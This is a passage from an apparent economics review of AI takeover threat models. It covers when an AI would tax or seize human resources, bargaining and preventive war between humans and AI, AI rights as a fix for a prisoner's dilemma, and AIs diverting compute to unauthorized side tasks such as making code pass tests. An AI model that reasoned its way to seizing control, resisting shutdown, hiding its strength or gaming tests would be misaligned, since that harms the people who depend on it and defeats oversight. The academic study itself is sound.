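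In the third case, a single AI rules people who have nowhere else to go. Thompson borrows economist Mancur Olson's idea that a ruler with lasting control of a territory has a stake in its prosperity. If the AI takes all the zinc, people have little reason to produce more. It can instead tax them as much as possible without making them stop working.

Let S be what the AI gains by seizing everything now, *s* what it collects in each later year from people who have lost everything, and T the yearly tax. (Here *s* is an amount, not the chance that a takeover succeeds, which is 1 in this model.) With a discount factor of *g*, taxing forever is worth

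T + *g*T + *g*²T + … = T/(1 − *g*),

and seizing is worth

S + *gs* + *g*²*s* + … = S + *gs*/(1 − *g*).

Multiplying both by 1 − *g* shows that taxing is at least as good when T ≥ (1 − *g*)S + *gs*, which rearranges to

*g* ≥ (S − T)/(S − *s*).

With S = 100, T = 10 and *s* = 2, the AI taxes if its discount factor is at least 90/98, or about 0.92.

Thompson thinks a superintelligent AI would easily be patient enough, because it has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. But the condition also depends on how much the AI could earn by investing what it seizes. Seizing gives it 90 more in the first year and 8 less in every later year. If it can invest the 90 at more than about 9% a year, it earns more than the 8 it gives up. An AI that could make its own economy grow by 20% a year would earn 18 a year from the 90, so it would seize however patient it was, unless people's output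 also grew quickly. The table shows how the result changes with the tax.

| Yearly tax | Lowest discount factor at which the AI taxes | Highest return on the loot at which it taxes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.92 | 9% |
| 25 | 0.77 | 31% |
| 50 | 0.51 | 96% |

People are safest from seizure when the AI can tax them heavily without discouraging them from producing. Thompson adds that the AI might gain by committing to a fixed tax, since people who trusted the AI not to raise it would produce more.

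Thompson also warns against designing AIs that care only about the near future, arguing that an impatient AI in power would seize everything. Other researchers have suggested such AIs because they should be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. Both may be right, because an impatient AI has less reason to take control in Saklakov's model but treats people worse if it has control in Thompson's.

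In the second and third cases the AI never trades, because it always gains more by skimming or taxing. Both cases are therefore consistent with step 4 of the takeover argument, that the AI would gain by taking control, and count only against step 6, about how bad the outcome would be. Thompson writes that slavery also fits the third case, since a patient owner would feed, heal and educate people as far as this raised their output. Many who fear a takeover would call that a catastrophe, but Thompson's conclusion that catastrophe is avoidable applies only to the seizure of everything people have.

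### An AI that pays in advance

Thompson's last case is an AI that has only one chance to take anything, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc, so it has no reason to preserve next year's output. Thompson borrows a solution from Peter Leeson's work on trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. People produce only what they need to live on, which leaves hardly anything to steal. The AI can then ignore them and get something elsewhere, or pay now for zinc they will produce later.

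Suppose the zinc is worth 10 to the AI on delivery and ignoring people is worth 8. The AI pays in advance if its discount factor between payment and delivery is at least 0.8. People then make the zinc because the AI would otherwise take what they have. By the payoffs in Thompson's model, an AI that pays in advance gives people the full benefit of trade, whereas one that taxes them gives nothing in return. Thompson nevertheless describes people as worse off when the AI pays in advance than under a ruler that taxes them.

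The model leaves out some options that a much stronger AI would have. It could take back its payment when it collects the zinc. It could also force people to work, so they couldn't carry out a threat to produce nothing. And people can withhold only what doesn't exist yet, so the AI can take their existing land, ore deposits and power stations without paying anyone.

### If the AI can use the land itself

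In the third case, the AI taxes only because T is greater than *s*, meaning that a population that has lost everything yields less each year than one that pays taxes. But after a seizure the AI could also use people's land, mines and energy itself. If U is what it would make from them in a year, U replaces *s* in the condition for taxing.

If U is 9, the AI taxes only if its discount factor is at least 90/91, or about 0.99. If U is more than 10, it gets more by seizing in the first year and in every later year, so it seizes however patient it is. A more patient AI would then gain more from seizing, because it places more weight on the later years.

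Thompson answers in a footnote that even if the AI is better than people at making zinc, its thinking may be more valuable when applied to interstellar engineering or tiny machines. People have less valuable things to do, so the AI does better to let them make the zinc. He also argues that an AI that needs nothing from people would have little reason to steal, and that if its activities did harm, people could pay it to limit them.

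But an AI that needs no human work may still want the land people live on, and people can't buy it off if it can take whatever they would pay with. Thompson's footnote is therefore the stronger reply, and it relies on an old idea from trade theory.

### What comparative advantage guarantees

In the early nineteenth century, David Ricardo showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours of work to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for each of those batches. Both want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Both save time because Freedonia makes more buns, where its advantage is greater.

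Yudkowsky argues that human work may be worth less to a superintelligent AI than the resources humans use, so he rejects the common conclusion that humans could always sell it something. Freedonia saves one hour by trading with Sylvania, and would save four at the hardest bargain Sylvania would accept. It would do better to take Sylvania's land if that saved it five hours.

He makes the same point about sunlight. Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, the same fraction as $77 of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune. Arnault won't give away $77 just because he is rich, and he won't pay $77 for a cookie he could buy for less elsewhere. Similarly, an AI that wanted all the Sun's energy wouldn't spare Earth's share just because it was small. It would do so only if it cared about people or could get more from them than it could make with the light.

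Noah Smith, an economics blogger, makes the best-known argument on the other side in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, on his blog Noahpinion. Suppose some computing power can do $1,000 worth of medical work or $2,000 worth of engineering, while a human doctor can do only $200 worth of medical work in the same time. It still makes sense to use the computing power for engineering and leave the patient to the doctor. Smith argues that cheaper computing doesn't change this, because a richer society finds more valuable uses for computing power. He concludes that people keep good jobs as long as something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people.

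Computing power is such a limit, but energy and land are not, since people need those too. Smith agrees that if owners of AI bid up the price of energy, people might be unable to afford food. He says cars replaced horses for a similar reason, because city land and human care had become more valuable in other uses. He doubts this will happen to people, because chip factories are so expensive that chips may run short before energy does, and because governments would step in. He also assumes humans own the AI. An AI that has taken control has no government above it, so only the shortage of chips would still protect people.

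Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, also treats people and machines as competitors for resources, according to the university's Darden School of Business. Suppose a person needs 8 units of energy a year to live, and does work that the AI would need 5 units to do itself. If the AI gives the person 4 units for the work, both gain. But the person needs another 4 from land or savings to survive. The AI would gain 3 units a year if it let the person die, took all 8 and used 5 to do the work itself. If chips were so scarce that it had no use for the extra energy, it would gain nothing by doing so.

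Ricardo's result is not enough even for people who worry only about jobs. *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* points out that it leaves open how high wages will be, how many jobs there will be and who will receive the gains. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) models an economy where AI can do all useful work and computing power grows without limit. Wages end up at no more than the value of the computing power needed to replace the worker. According to Fortune (2026), Restrepo says average wages would be higher than before such AI if computing power and human skill were the only scarce resources.

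In this model, AI has to work on every task that growth depends on, including those people also do, because the limited number of people would otherwise eventually hold back the whole economy. Output then grows with computing power, while wages stay below a fixed ceiling and labor's share of income falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second for a human brain, and up to 10⁵⁴ for all the computers humanity might eventually build. Ten billion brains at the upper estimate would total only 10²⁸.

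This helps workers whose property is safe but hurts people facing an AI that can take theirs. *AGI & War* argues that powerful countries now prefer trade to conquest because most of a country's value lies in its people, who are hard to control and easily harmed by war. If AI makes human work cheap, people will live off their property, which is easier to steal.

Suppose a territory produces 100 a year, 60 from human work and 40 from land and machines. An AI that removed the people would keep the 40, provided it could run the land and machines just as well. If it taxed all output at 50%, it would collect 50, so a sufficiently patient AI would tax. If human work produced only 10 of the 100, removing the people would leave the AI with 90. It would then have to tax output at more than 90% to do better, which might not leave people enough to live on. A fall in labor's share of output, which does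 no harm in Restrepo's economy, therefore removes the reason Thompson's AI has for keeping people alive.

*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* argues that both sides misuse Ricardo. The countries in his model own themselves and can refuse to trade, so trade must leave each at least as well off as it would be without trade. Horses could not refuse, so his result did not protect them and their fate does not refute it. The paper adds that an AI able to seize everything might not have to choose between people's land and their labor, because it could take the land and force them to work. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* concludes that if people already have protection, comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with them, but that it does not itself protect them.

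Thompson's footnote therefore gives the AI a reason to want human work done, but not a reason to leave people the land. It would have that second reason only if their work were worth more than its own use of what they consume. Trade might harm people even if the AI respected their property. A commenter on Hudson's post argued that a superintelligent AI could spot inconsistencies in people's beliefs and sell them bets that were sure to lose. In this argument, people would eventually run out of money or refuse to trade, and then the AI could profit only by taking their goods.

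### An AI that can't trust its helpers

The AI may also hold back because gaining power is dangerous to it. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) starts from a "jungle" economy, in which the strong take what they like from the weak, exercising power uses up no resources, and nobody can form alliances. In this economy, an AI that is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources takes everything, as in Hudson's model.

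Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, then supposes that the AI starts with no strength and must spend resources to gain it. Suppose each tenth of humanity, from the weakest to the strongest, owns 10 units of resources, and the AI must always spend 4 to become strong enough to rob the next tenth. Each step gains it a net 6, so it continues until it has everything. It can use what it has already taken for each step, as long as the first requires no spending. Gans notes that philosophers usually explain the first step by the AI's ability to persuade people or trade services with them.

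So far the AI improves itself directly. Gans now assumes that an AI can improve only by switching on other AIs with specialized goals, and that only an AI built to gain power can gain it. To gain power, an AI that wants paperclips would therefore have to switch on a stronger AI that wants power. The stronger AI would have different interests, would want more than the paperclip AI owns and could take all of it, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips. The paperclip AI foresees this and never switches the stronger AI on. It does switch on AIs that do research, because they gain no power over it. Without the power to steal, it has to get its resources by voluntary trade, so people can't end up worse off.

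The paperclip AI could build a helper whose goal is to collect resources and hand them over, but Gans argues that the helper would use up resources its maker wanted for paperclips. The helper could never be certain its job was finished, and being switched off is irreversible, so it would keep itself running and keep gaining power in case it was still needed.

Gans is less sure about an AI that can improve itself without creating a separate agent and keep its original goal as it does so. Such an AI has no helper to fear, so the earlier result holds again and it takes everything. Gans says the paper can't determine which kind of AI is more likely and suggests that researchers study this question. Copying raises a similar problem, because if an AI wants as many paperclips as possible and doesn't mind who makes them, an exact copy of it has no conflicting interest.

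The result also depends on the assumption that the helper is certain to turn on its maker. Suppose the paperclip AI gets a payoff of 10 by trading. It could instead switch on a helper, which would give it 1,000 if the helper obeys and nothing otherwise. Switching on the helper then has the higher expected payoff if the chance of obedience is above 1%. Companies that build AI they aren't sure they can control are taking a similar gamble.

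Thompson sets Gans's argument aside to study the harder case of an AI strong enough to control any helpers it makes. This suits his purpose, since his AI can already take everything. But control over helpers matters a great deal for an AI that still has to gain power. If people found a reliable way to give an AI the goals they wanted, a misaligned AI that learned the method could use it on its own helpers and would lose its reason for restraint.

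In a later blog post, Gans offers a simpler reason for optimism. He takes the usual fear to be that an AI would kill people because it felt threatened by them, and argues that it would have no need to, because people value AI too much to slow its development or threaten its existence. In Saklakov's model, too, an AI that people never shut down has no reason to rebel. However, companies regularly replace valuable models with better ones, so a model's value to people doesn't guarantee its survival. The argument also covers only an AI that kills out of fear, whereas Hudson's AI kills people for their goods.

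## Bargaining and broken promises between humans and AI

Hudson's AI can't lose a fight, but if people and an AI could seriously damage each other, both sides would have a reason to settle. Political scientists have long studied this situation between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational leaders ever fight when war destroys part of what they are fighting over. Both sides would do better to agree on a division beforehand and avoid the damage, so conflicting interests alone can't explain war.

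### The range of peaceful deals

In a simple example, humans and an AI can fight over a prize worth 100 or agree to split it. Humans have a 60% chance of winning all of it in a war, the AI has a 40% chance, and fighting costs each side 10. Humans therefore expect 60 − 10 = 50 from war and the AI expects 40 − 10 = 30, so neither side has a reason to fight if a deal gives humans between 50 and 70. In general, such a deal can give a side as little as its expected winnings minus its own costs, or as much as its expected winnings plus the other side's costs. The range is 20 wide here because war would cost the two sides 20 in total.

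A stronger AI gets better terms, but its strength alone doesn't cause a war. If the two sides were dividing 100 units, a war would take 10 from each, and the AI had a 90% chance of winning, humans would expect 0 from fighting and the AI would expect 80. Both sides would then prefer any deal that gave humans between 0 and 20. People who fear a takeover might say that humans had already lost, but the loss would come through bargaining, whereas step 4 of the takeover argument predicts that the AI gains more by taking control than by cooperating.

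Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide the prize and that neither likes to gamble. He thinks this is plausible for national leaders, who normally want to keep their territory and power, but it may not hold for an AI. If an AI had no use for anything less than the whole prize, it would see no value in a 50-50 split and a lot in a 40% chance of winning. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, points out that even then both sides would do better to draw lots with the same odds as the war, since this avoids the damage. But the loser would have to hand everything over, and might prefer to fight once it had lost the draw. The obstacle is therefore that neither side can trust the other to keep the agreement.

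### When the sides disagree about who would win

The deal can also fail if both sides are too confident. If humans put their chance of winning at 75% and the AI puts its own at 50%, humans want at least 65 and the AI at least 40, a total of 105 when only 100 is available. With these costs, no deal is acceptable to both sides once their estimates add up to more than 120%.

Fearon argues that two rational sides could correct their estimates of who would win by sharing information, but each gains by misleading the other. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50-50 chance if it attacked at once. Japan couldn't correct the Russians' estimate because they had no reason to believe its claims, and explaining its plans could have made those plans fail.

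A side that knows it is unsure of its opponent's strength may still choose to risk war. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing 100, war would cost each side 10, and the AI's chance of winning is equally likely to be 30% or 60%. Humans make one final offer. If they offer 50, even the stronger AI accepts, and humans keep 50. If they offer 20, only the weaker AI accepts. Humans then keep 80 half the time and fight the other half, when they expect 30, for an average of 55. They therefore do better with the low offer, despite the risk of war. The AI can't prevent this by announcing that it is strong, since a weak AI would say the same.

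The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, argues that bargaining failures are especially likely between humans and AI. He considers AIs of roughly human power, since a vastly stronger AI would have as little reason to bargain with people as people have to bargain with ants. The odds of victory are hard to estimate because test scores don't translate into them, nobody has fought such a war, and nobody can read an AI's plans from its parameters. Goldstein recognizes that this uncertainty doesn't by itself make the two sides disagree about the odds, and adds that humans and AIs may analyze evidence differently and that many people may refuse to believe an AI could win.

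Goldstein recommends better measurement of AI capabilities and more research on how AI systems work internally. In the example, humans who could tell the two AIs apart would offer each one what it required. The humans would keep 65 on average instead of 55, there would be no war, and neither AI would be worse off.

### When one side is getting stronger

Even if both sides know the odds of winning a war exactly, a deal can fail when those odds are changing. Suppose humans and an AI are bargaining over a prize that yields 100 a year for five years. A single war settles who gets the prize for all the remaining years, and the damage reduces each side's payoff by 10 in each of those years. The AI's chance of winning starts at 40% and rises by 10 points a year. Each year, the AI demands the most that humans will accept instead of fighting.

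| Year | AI's chance of winning | What humans expect from fighting now, over all remaining years | Humans' share that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 250 | 90 |
| 2 | 50% | 160 | 70 |
| 3 | 60% | 90 | 50 |
| 4 | 70% | 40 | 30 |
| 5 | 80% | 10 | 10 |

Humans' shares add up to 250, as much as they could expect from fighting in the first year, so they can accept a steady decline in those shares. The AI also gets 250, compared with 150 from a war in the first year.

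If the AI's chance of winning rises by 15 points a year instead, humans expect only 140 from fighting in the second year. To make them wait, the AI would have to give them 110 in the first year, but only 100 is available, so they fight at once. Both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans 60 every year, which would bring humans 300 and the AI 200. But by the second year humans would accept 35 a year rather than fight, so the AI would cut their share to 35. Humans can foresee this, and the AI has no way to commit itself to keep giving them 60.

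In this example the deal holds if the rise is at most 12.5 points a year. If the prize lasted ten years, the limit would be about 5.6 points, because humans would have more future income to lose. The result also depends on who sets the terms. If humans could claim all the gains from peace in later years, a rise of 15 points a year would not lead to war, but a jump from 40% to more than 72.5% in one year still would. Powell proves more generally that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power in one period is larger than what the two sides save by not fighting.

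In Fearon's account of preventive war, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears that its rival will attack later. When the model is applied to AI, humans are the declining side and have a motive to strike first. An AI that expects this has a motive to strike earlier or to hide its growing strength.

Goldstein expects the AI's power to shift quickly, because more data and computing power reliably improve AI systems, some abilities appear suddenly, and AIs may improve themselves. He proposes capping the growth of their capabilities. In the example, the cap also helps the AI, which gets 250 in peace if it grows by 10 points a year but 150 in war if it grows by 15. Humans could trust a cap if they controlled the AI's computing power, but they would have less reason to trust the AI's promise to limit itself.

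The two sides might also bargain over power itself. Goldstein's examples are an off switch and a right to self-improvement. He sees no obvious compromise on self-improvement, since even a limited right would shift power somewhat. A later result by Fearon, which Powell describes, implies that this is too pessimistic. When each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, rational sides can keep bargaining without fighting. A single concession would have to shift the odds a lot to make war certain. If war destroyed a fifth of everything at stake, the shift would have to be at least 25 percentage points between patient sides. People can ration computing power in small amounts, but an off switch is harder to divide.

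### The relation as a prisoner's dilemma

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from a simpler game in which neither side can make a deal. Each side either attacks or ignores the other. A human attack includes shutting the AI down or retraining it, and an AI attack is an attempt to disempower people permanently. The payoff numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters.

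| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets a higher payoff by attacking, whether the other side attacks (1,000 instead of 0) or not (5,000 instead of 3,000). This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein argue that current law leads to this dilemma because an AI is its owner's property. The company that owns a misaligned AI gains by replacing it with a better one, while most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

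They don't expect threats of punishment to help, since the AI already expects humans to shut it down. A right not to be deleted might help, by making it better for the AI to obey than to rebel. In their example, humans would get 5,000 by attacking an AI that doesn't fight back. If they give up 1,500 of that, the AI prefers the 1,500 it gets from obedience to the 1,000 it would get from war. But this depends on the exact numbers. If a successful attack were worth 3,999, humans would have to give up 1,000 to keep the AI obedient. That would leave them 2,999, less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving it alone, and an AI left alone would attack. More generous rights also require humans to give up more, so an AI has reason to doubt that those rights will last.

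Salib and Goldstein prefer to give AIs rights that corporations already have: to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract not to go to war would be worthless, because no court could enforce it after a takeover. But courts can enforce a contract to design a vaccine in exchange for computing power. In their model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side, and the two sides can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking.

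Discounting can overturn the result, though the paper ignores it and says that including it would generally just mean more trades. With a discount factor of *g*, trading forever is worth 3/(1 − *g*), which exceeds 5,000 only if *g* is above 0.9994. If the sides trade once a day, each must value a gain a year away at about 80% or more of the same gain today. An impatient AI, or a company that expects a rival to overtake it within months, would still attack. The result also requires that neither side knows when the trading will end.

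### The relation as an assurance game

When trade is valuable enough, the payoffs look like this.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI trades | AI 0, humans 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

In Salib and Goldstein's model, contracts turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, which has two equilibria, one in which both sides trust each other and one in which both attack. Cooperation does not become the dominant strategy, although they write that it does, because a side that expects an attack still gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading.

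The larger the gains from trade, the less trust each side needs. When peace is worth 6,000 to each side, a side should trade only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to trade too. When peace is worth 10,000, a likelihood of one in six is enough.

Fearon doubts that assurance games often lead states to war, because a few countries that only need to coordinate can talk to each other. Powell also considers the game a weak explanation of war, since it doesn't explain why the sides would end up in the worse equilibrium. Goldstein is less hopeful about coordination between humans and AI. He uses an assurance game to ask whether a war between them would stay limited, and argues that human enemies hold back by relying on shared boundaries, such as coastlines or the line between soldiers and civilians. An AI may have no territory or civilians, and its data centers may be inside human cities.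 He suggests giving AIs a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica.

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that one could model the original relation as an assurance game, and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case. Which game fits depends on whether a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If an attack on an unprepared opponent worked only half the time and otherwise left the attacker with nothing, the expected payoff from attacking would fall from the 5,000 in their first table to 2,500. That is less than the 3,000 from peace, so peace would be an equilibrium even without new rights.

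Repeated dealings alone don't ensure that either side keeps its promises. In Fearon's example, two gunslingers both prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can punish a betrayal once he is dead, however long they expected to live side by side. Trade works in Salib and Goldstein's model only because it eventually makes the other party worth more alive than dead.

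Peace is possible only if both sides prefer it to launching a surprise attack. If the AI gets 5,000 from a surprise attack and 4,000 from peace, it attacks whatever humans do. Humans who know this will attack too, even if they would have preferred peace. This is Saklakov's no-peace result in another form.

Which game applies would therefore depend on facts such as whether people can retaliate and how much the AI needs human work. People can make a surprise attack less attractive by keeping the ability to retaliate, and Salib and Goldstein mention a system that would destroy resources valuable to the AI after a takeover. An attack becomes more attractive as the AI needs human work less, and Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails in the long run if human work loses its value. History between states gives some support to the view that striking first is not always the best choice,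 though there is no such record for humans and AI. Fearon notes that the powers that went to war in 1914 had lived at peace with the same weapons before that July.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (Mossakowski and Grass, 2026) proposes that people gradually reduce their control over a developing AI and negotiate with it. It cites the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's argument that efforts to keep control could provoke the catastrophe they are meant to prevent. The paper proposes analyzing the relation with different solution concepts. One is the Berge equilibrium, in which each side's choice is the best one for the other side. Mutual peace is a Berge equilibrium even in the prisoner's dilemma above, but this only helps if the AI cares about what humans get, which is the point in dispute. Another is the correlated equilibrium, in which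 both sides follow a shared signal because neither gains by ignoring it. A signal can help in the assurance game, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma each side would gain by ignoring a signal to keep the peace.

### Rights also give AIs resources

An AI with property can buy computing power, which may improve its chance of winning a war. In the five-year example, if trade raised the AI's growth from 10 to 15 points a year, humans would have a reason to attack in the first year. But trade also adds to output, and if it added more than 10 in the first year, the AI could give humans the 110 they need to wait. Whether humans still have a reason to attack therefore depends on whether the gains from trade grow faster than the danger from the AI's new wealth. Salib and Goldstein's table doesn't show which grows faster, because it keeps the payoff from attacking at 5,000 however many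 trades have taken place.

Salib and Goldstein's contract game also leaves out an option humans have now, which is to make the AI work without paying it. They say contracts make both parties richer, which is true compared with no exchange at all. But a company that already owns everything its AI produces would lose by having to pay for it, so it would have reason to lobby against the law, or later for its repeal, even if humanity as a whole gained.

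There is evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one randomized trial, Israelis who got the chance to trade a portfolio of Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. The trial is good evidence about people, but it can't show how an AI would respond.

### Whether either side could keep a promise

The less an AI trusts humans, the more they have to promise to keep it loyal. An AI with a 10% chance of winning 1,000 from a takeover has to be promised 100 if it fully trusts them, 200 if it thinks they keep their promises half the time, and 1,000, the full value of the takeover, if it thinks they keep one promise in ten. Salib and Goldstein rely on law to make the promise credible, because judges, police and officials tend to enforce the rules that exist. They accept that legislators can change those rules, so in the long run the promise depends on humans' interest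 in keeping it.

Humans could instead give the AI computing power first, much as Thompson's AI pays for zinc in advance. The AI then doesn't need to trust them, but they have to trust the AI, which may take the computing power and do nothing in return. Giving small amounts limits that loss, but it also limits how much loyalty humans can get in exchange.

To hold an AI to a promise, people also have to know which AI made it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out that AIs can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, so a penalty may fall on a system that had no part in the offence. They propose the "A-corp", a company that people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court, and it would act only through a secure digital certificate. The AIs in charge would have reason to share control only with AIs that had the same goals, since others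 might spend the company's money on their own projects. Over time, each company should come to behave like a single agent with property to lose.

This would also let a court take the company's assets when an AI can't pay a fine because it owns nothing. That could deter fraud or breaking a delivery contract, but it would hardly deter an AI that expected to win control.

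## Whether market prices restrain a misaligned AI

Computing power that a firm's AI spends on its own ends earns nothing for the firm. An AI that values the firm's profit therefore gives something up by misusing computing power, even if no court punishes it. How much it gives up depends on wages and prices, which change when many firms' AIs misbehave at once. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, models this in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*.

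### A firm's AI with a side task

Each firm in the model owns computing capacity A and hands it to an AI. The AI puts an amount *a* into useful work and diverts the rest, *b*, to a task that nobody authorized. In a software company, the useful work might be writing reliable programs, and the side task might be making code pass tests without solving the customer's problem. Once the AI has split the capacity, the firm hires workers to go with the useful part. The AI chooses the split that maximizes

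*m*Π(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

Here Π(*a*) is the firm's profit, and *m* is the fraction of it that people can expect to keep, which is below 1 if a disaster might destroy some of the profit. The term *f*(*b*) is the AI's score on the side task, a proxy that the owner doesn't value. Each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the score than the one before.

The AI diverts capacity until the last diverted unit adds as much to its score as it takes from the profit. With Pinter's formula for the score, that point is

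*m*Π′(*a*) = ψ/(*b*₀ + *b*).

The left side is the profit people can expect to keep from one more unit of useful capacity, and the right side is the extra score from one more diverted unit. The weight ψ measures how much the AI cares about the score, and *b*₀ measures how slowly the gains from the side task diminish. If ψ is small enough, diverting even the first unit loses more in profit than it adds in score, so a misaligned AI does only useful work.

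The owner knows the AI's goal but can't dictate how it uses the capacity. In the bonus example, the principal could make effort worthwhile by paying for results. Here the owner can't change the AI's reward, so only the market can restrain the AI.

Suppose all the AIs divert so much that useful capacity halves. Firms then want fewer workers at the old wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until firms employ all of them again, and cheaper workers make the remaining useful capacity more profitable. With the values in Pinter's main illustration, one more unit of useful capacity would earn 59% more at the old wage because useful capacity is scarcer. After the wage falls by 13%, the increase would be 74%. Falling wages therefore add to the AI's reason to return to useful work, but account for only about a fifth of the increase.

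Pinter also assumes that diversion makes a disaster more likely for everyone. An AI's unauthorized actions can harm other firms, as in the July 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. A failure at one firm can also spread through shared software. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike coincided with network disruptions at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals researchers examined.

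If total diversion is X, the chance of such a common loss, which destroys a fixed fraction of output, is 1 − e^(−ξX), where ξ measures how dangerous diversion is. More diversion lowers *m* and with it the reward for useful work. It doesn't lower the score, since an AI can get credit for passing a test today even if the firm loses its income tomorrow. The risk of a common loss therefore makes prices less effective at restraining diversion. If the loss cut the score in the same proportion as the profit, the risk would no longer weaken that restraint, but the AIs would still divert some capacity and people would still bear the risk.

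### Two outcomes from the same starting point

Each AI's diversion now depends on how much it expects the others to divert. In Pinter's example, which has a total capacity of 1, a ψ of 0.023 and a common loss that destroys 99% of output, three levels of diversion are consistent with what the AIs expect.

| Capacity diverted | Output before any loss | Chance of a common loss | Income people can expect to keep |
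|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.99 | 14% | 86% |
| 35% | 0.92 | 83% | 18% |
| 87% | 0.66 | 99% | 2% |

The middle row is unstable. If the AIs expect slightly more than 35%, they divert more than they expected, and they revise their expectations upward until they reach 87%. If they expect slightly less, they end up at 3%. At 3%, a loss is unlikely enough for useful work to be worthwhile, but at 87%, the AIs expect people to lose nearly all the profit, so they have little to gain except the score.

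Even the low outcome has an alarming 14% chance of losing 99% of output. Without the common risk, the same AIs would divert only about 1.4% of capacity, so the risk more than doubles diversion even where prices restrain it most.

The high outcome is also worse for the AIs, each of which gets about 0.06 by the measure it maximizes, compared with 0.52 in the low outcome. No AI can escape the high outcome alone, because each is too small to affect the chance of a loss. An AI in the high outcome also has much less to lose by rebelling. If a takeover had a 10% chance of success and failure carried no penalty, the loyalty inequality implies that it would take a prize of 5.2 to tempt an AI in the low outcome but only 0.6 in the high one.

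A small change in what the AIs want can move the economy from one outcome to the other. As ψ rises from 0.023 to 0.0272, diversion in the low outcome grows from 3% to about 15%. Beyond that point the low outcome no longer exists, and diversion jumps to about 90%. Reversing the jump could take a much larger change, because if the AIs keep expecting heavy diversion, that expectation remains self-fulfilling until ψ falls below 0.0167.

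These numbers show that two outcomes are possible, but they don't show that they are likely. The central values that Pinter collected from language models imply a single outcome with little diversion.

### Too much AI in one sector, too little in another

Pinter next lets owners choose how much capacity to install. Each owner expects its AI to divert some of it, but takes wages and the chance of a common loss as given. When all owners expand together, firms compete for the same workers and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable, so the AIs divert more. This makes the common loss more likely, which hurts people directly and leads the AIs to divert even more.

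In the numerical example, owners install 1 unit of capacity and the AIs divert about a third of it. At that level, the marginal cost of capacity, measured in human welfare, is 0.200 per unit. The marginal benefit is also 0.200 for the owner but only 0.141 for society, so welfare would be highest if owners installed only 0.86 units.

About 0.044 of the 0.059 gap comes directly from the greater chance of a loss, 0.012 from higher wages, and 0.003 from the further diversion that the risk encourages. Most of the result is therefore the familiar argument about pollution, that firms do too much of something that harms others. Anyone who accepts that diversion raises the chance of disaster could reach that conclusion without a theory of how prices affect AI. If firms hired their workers before the AI split the capacity, only the wage part of the gap would disappear.

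The conclusion can reverse when there are two sectors. Suppose the final product combines software with consumer devices, and AIs work on both. If device makers install more AI capacity, they produce more devices, which makes software relatively scarce and raises its price. The software AIs then have a reason to move capacity from their side task back to writing software. Device makers don't count this benefit when they decide how much capacity to install, so they install too little.

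In Pinter's example, the software AIs divert 61% of their capacity and the device AIs 0.25%. Each unit of capacity that software makers add raises diversion in the whole economy by 0.63 units, while each unit that device makers add lowers it by about 0.02. A charge on software capacity would therefore raise welfare, and a charge on device capacity would lower it. The same charge on both, at about 10% of the cost of adding capacity, would help slightly. It would cut the chance of a common loss from 2.07% to 2.00%, and people would gain as much as from a 0.047% rise in consumption.

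The exception is also somewhat sensitive to the model's assumptions. Pinter tried 27 combinations of weights on the AIs' scores. More device capacity raised welfare in 25 of them but reduced total diversion in only 14. The welfare gain also depends on the device AIs running out of ways to improve their score almost at once. If their opportunities lasted 300 times as long, more device capacity would lower welfare. And if buyers could easily replace software with devices, scarce software would not become expensive enough to draw the software AIs back to useful work.

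### Verification and a common controller

Owners might also pay to check the AI's work, for example with hidden tests that make it harder to earn credit for code that doesn't do its job. In the model, such verification lowers ψ. Pinter finds that without a common risk, firms buy slightly too much of it. Each owner expects verification to pay off at the current wage, but when every firm verifies more, useful production grows and wages rise. Useful work then becomes less profitable and the AIs shift back towards the side task, so the owners gain less from verification than they expected.

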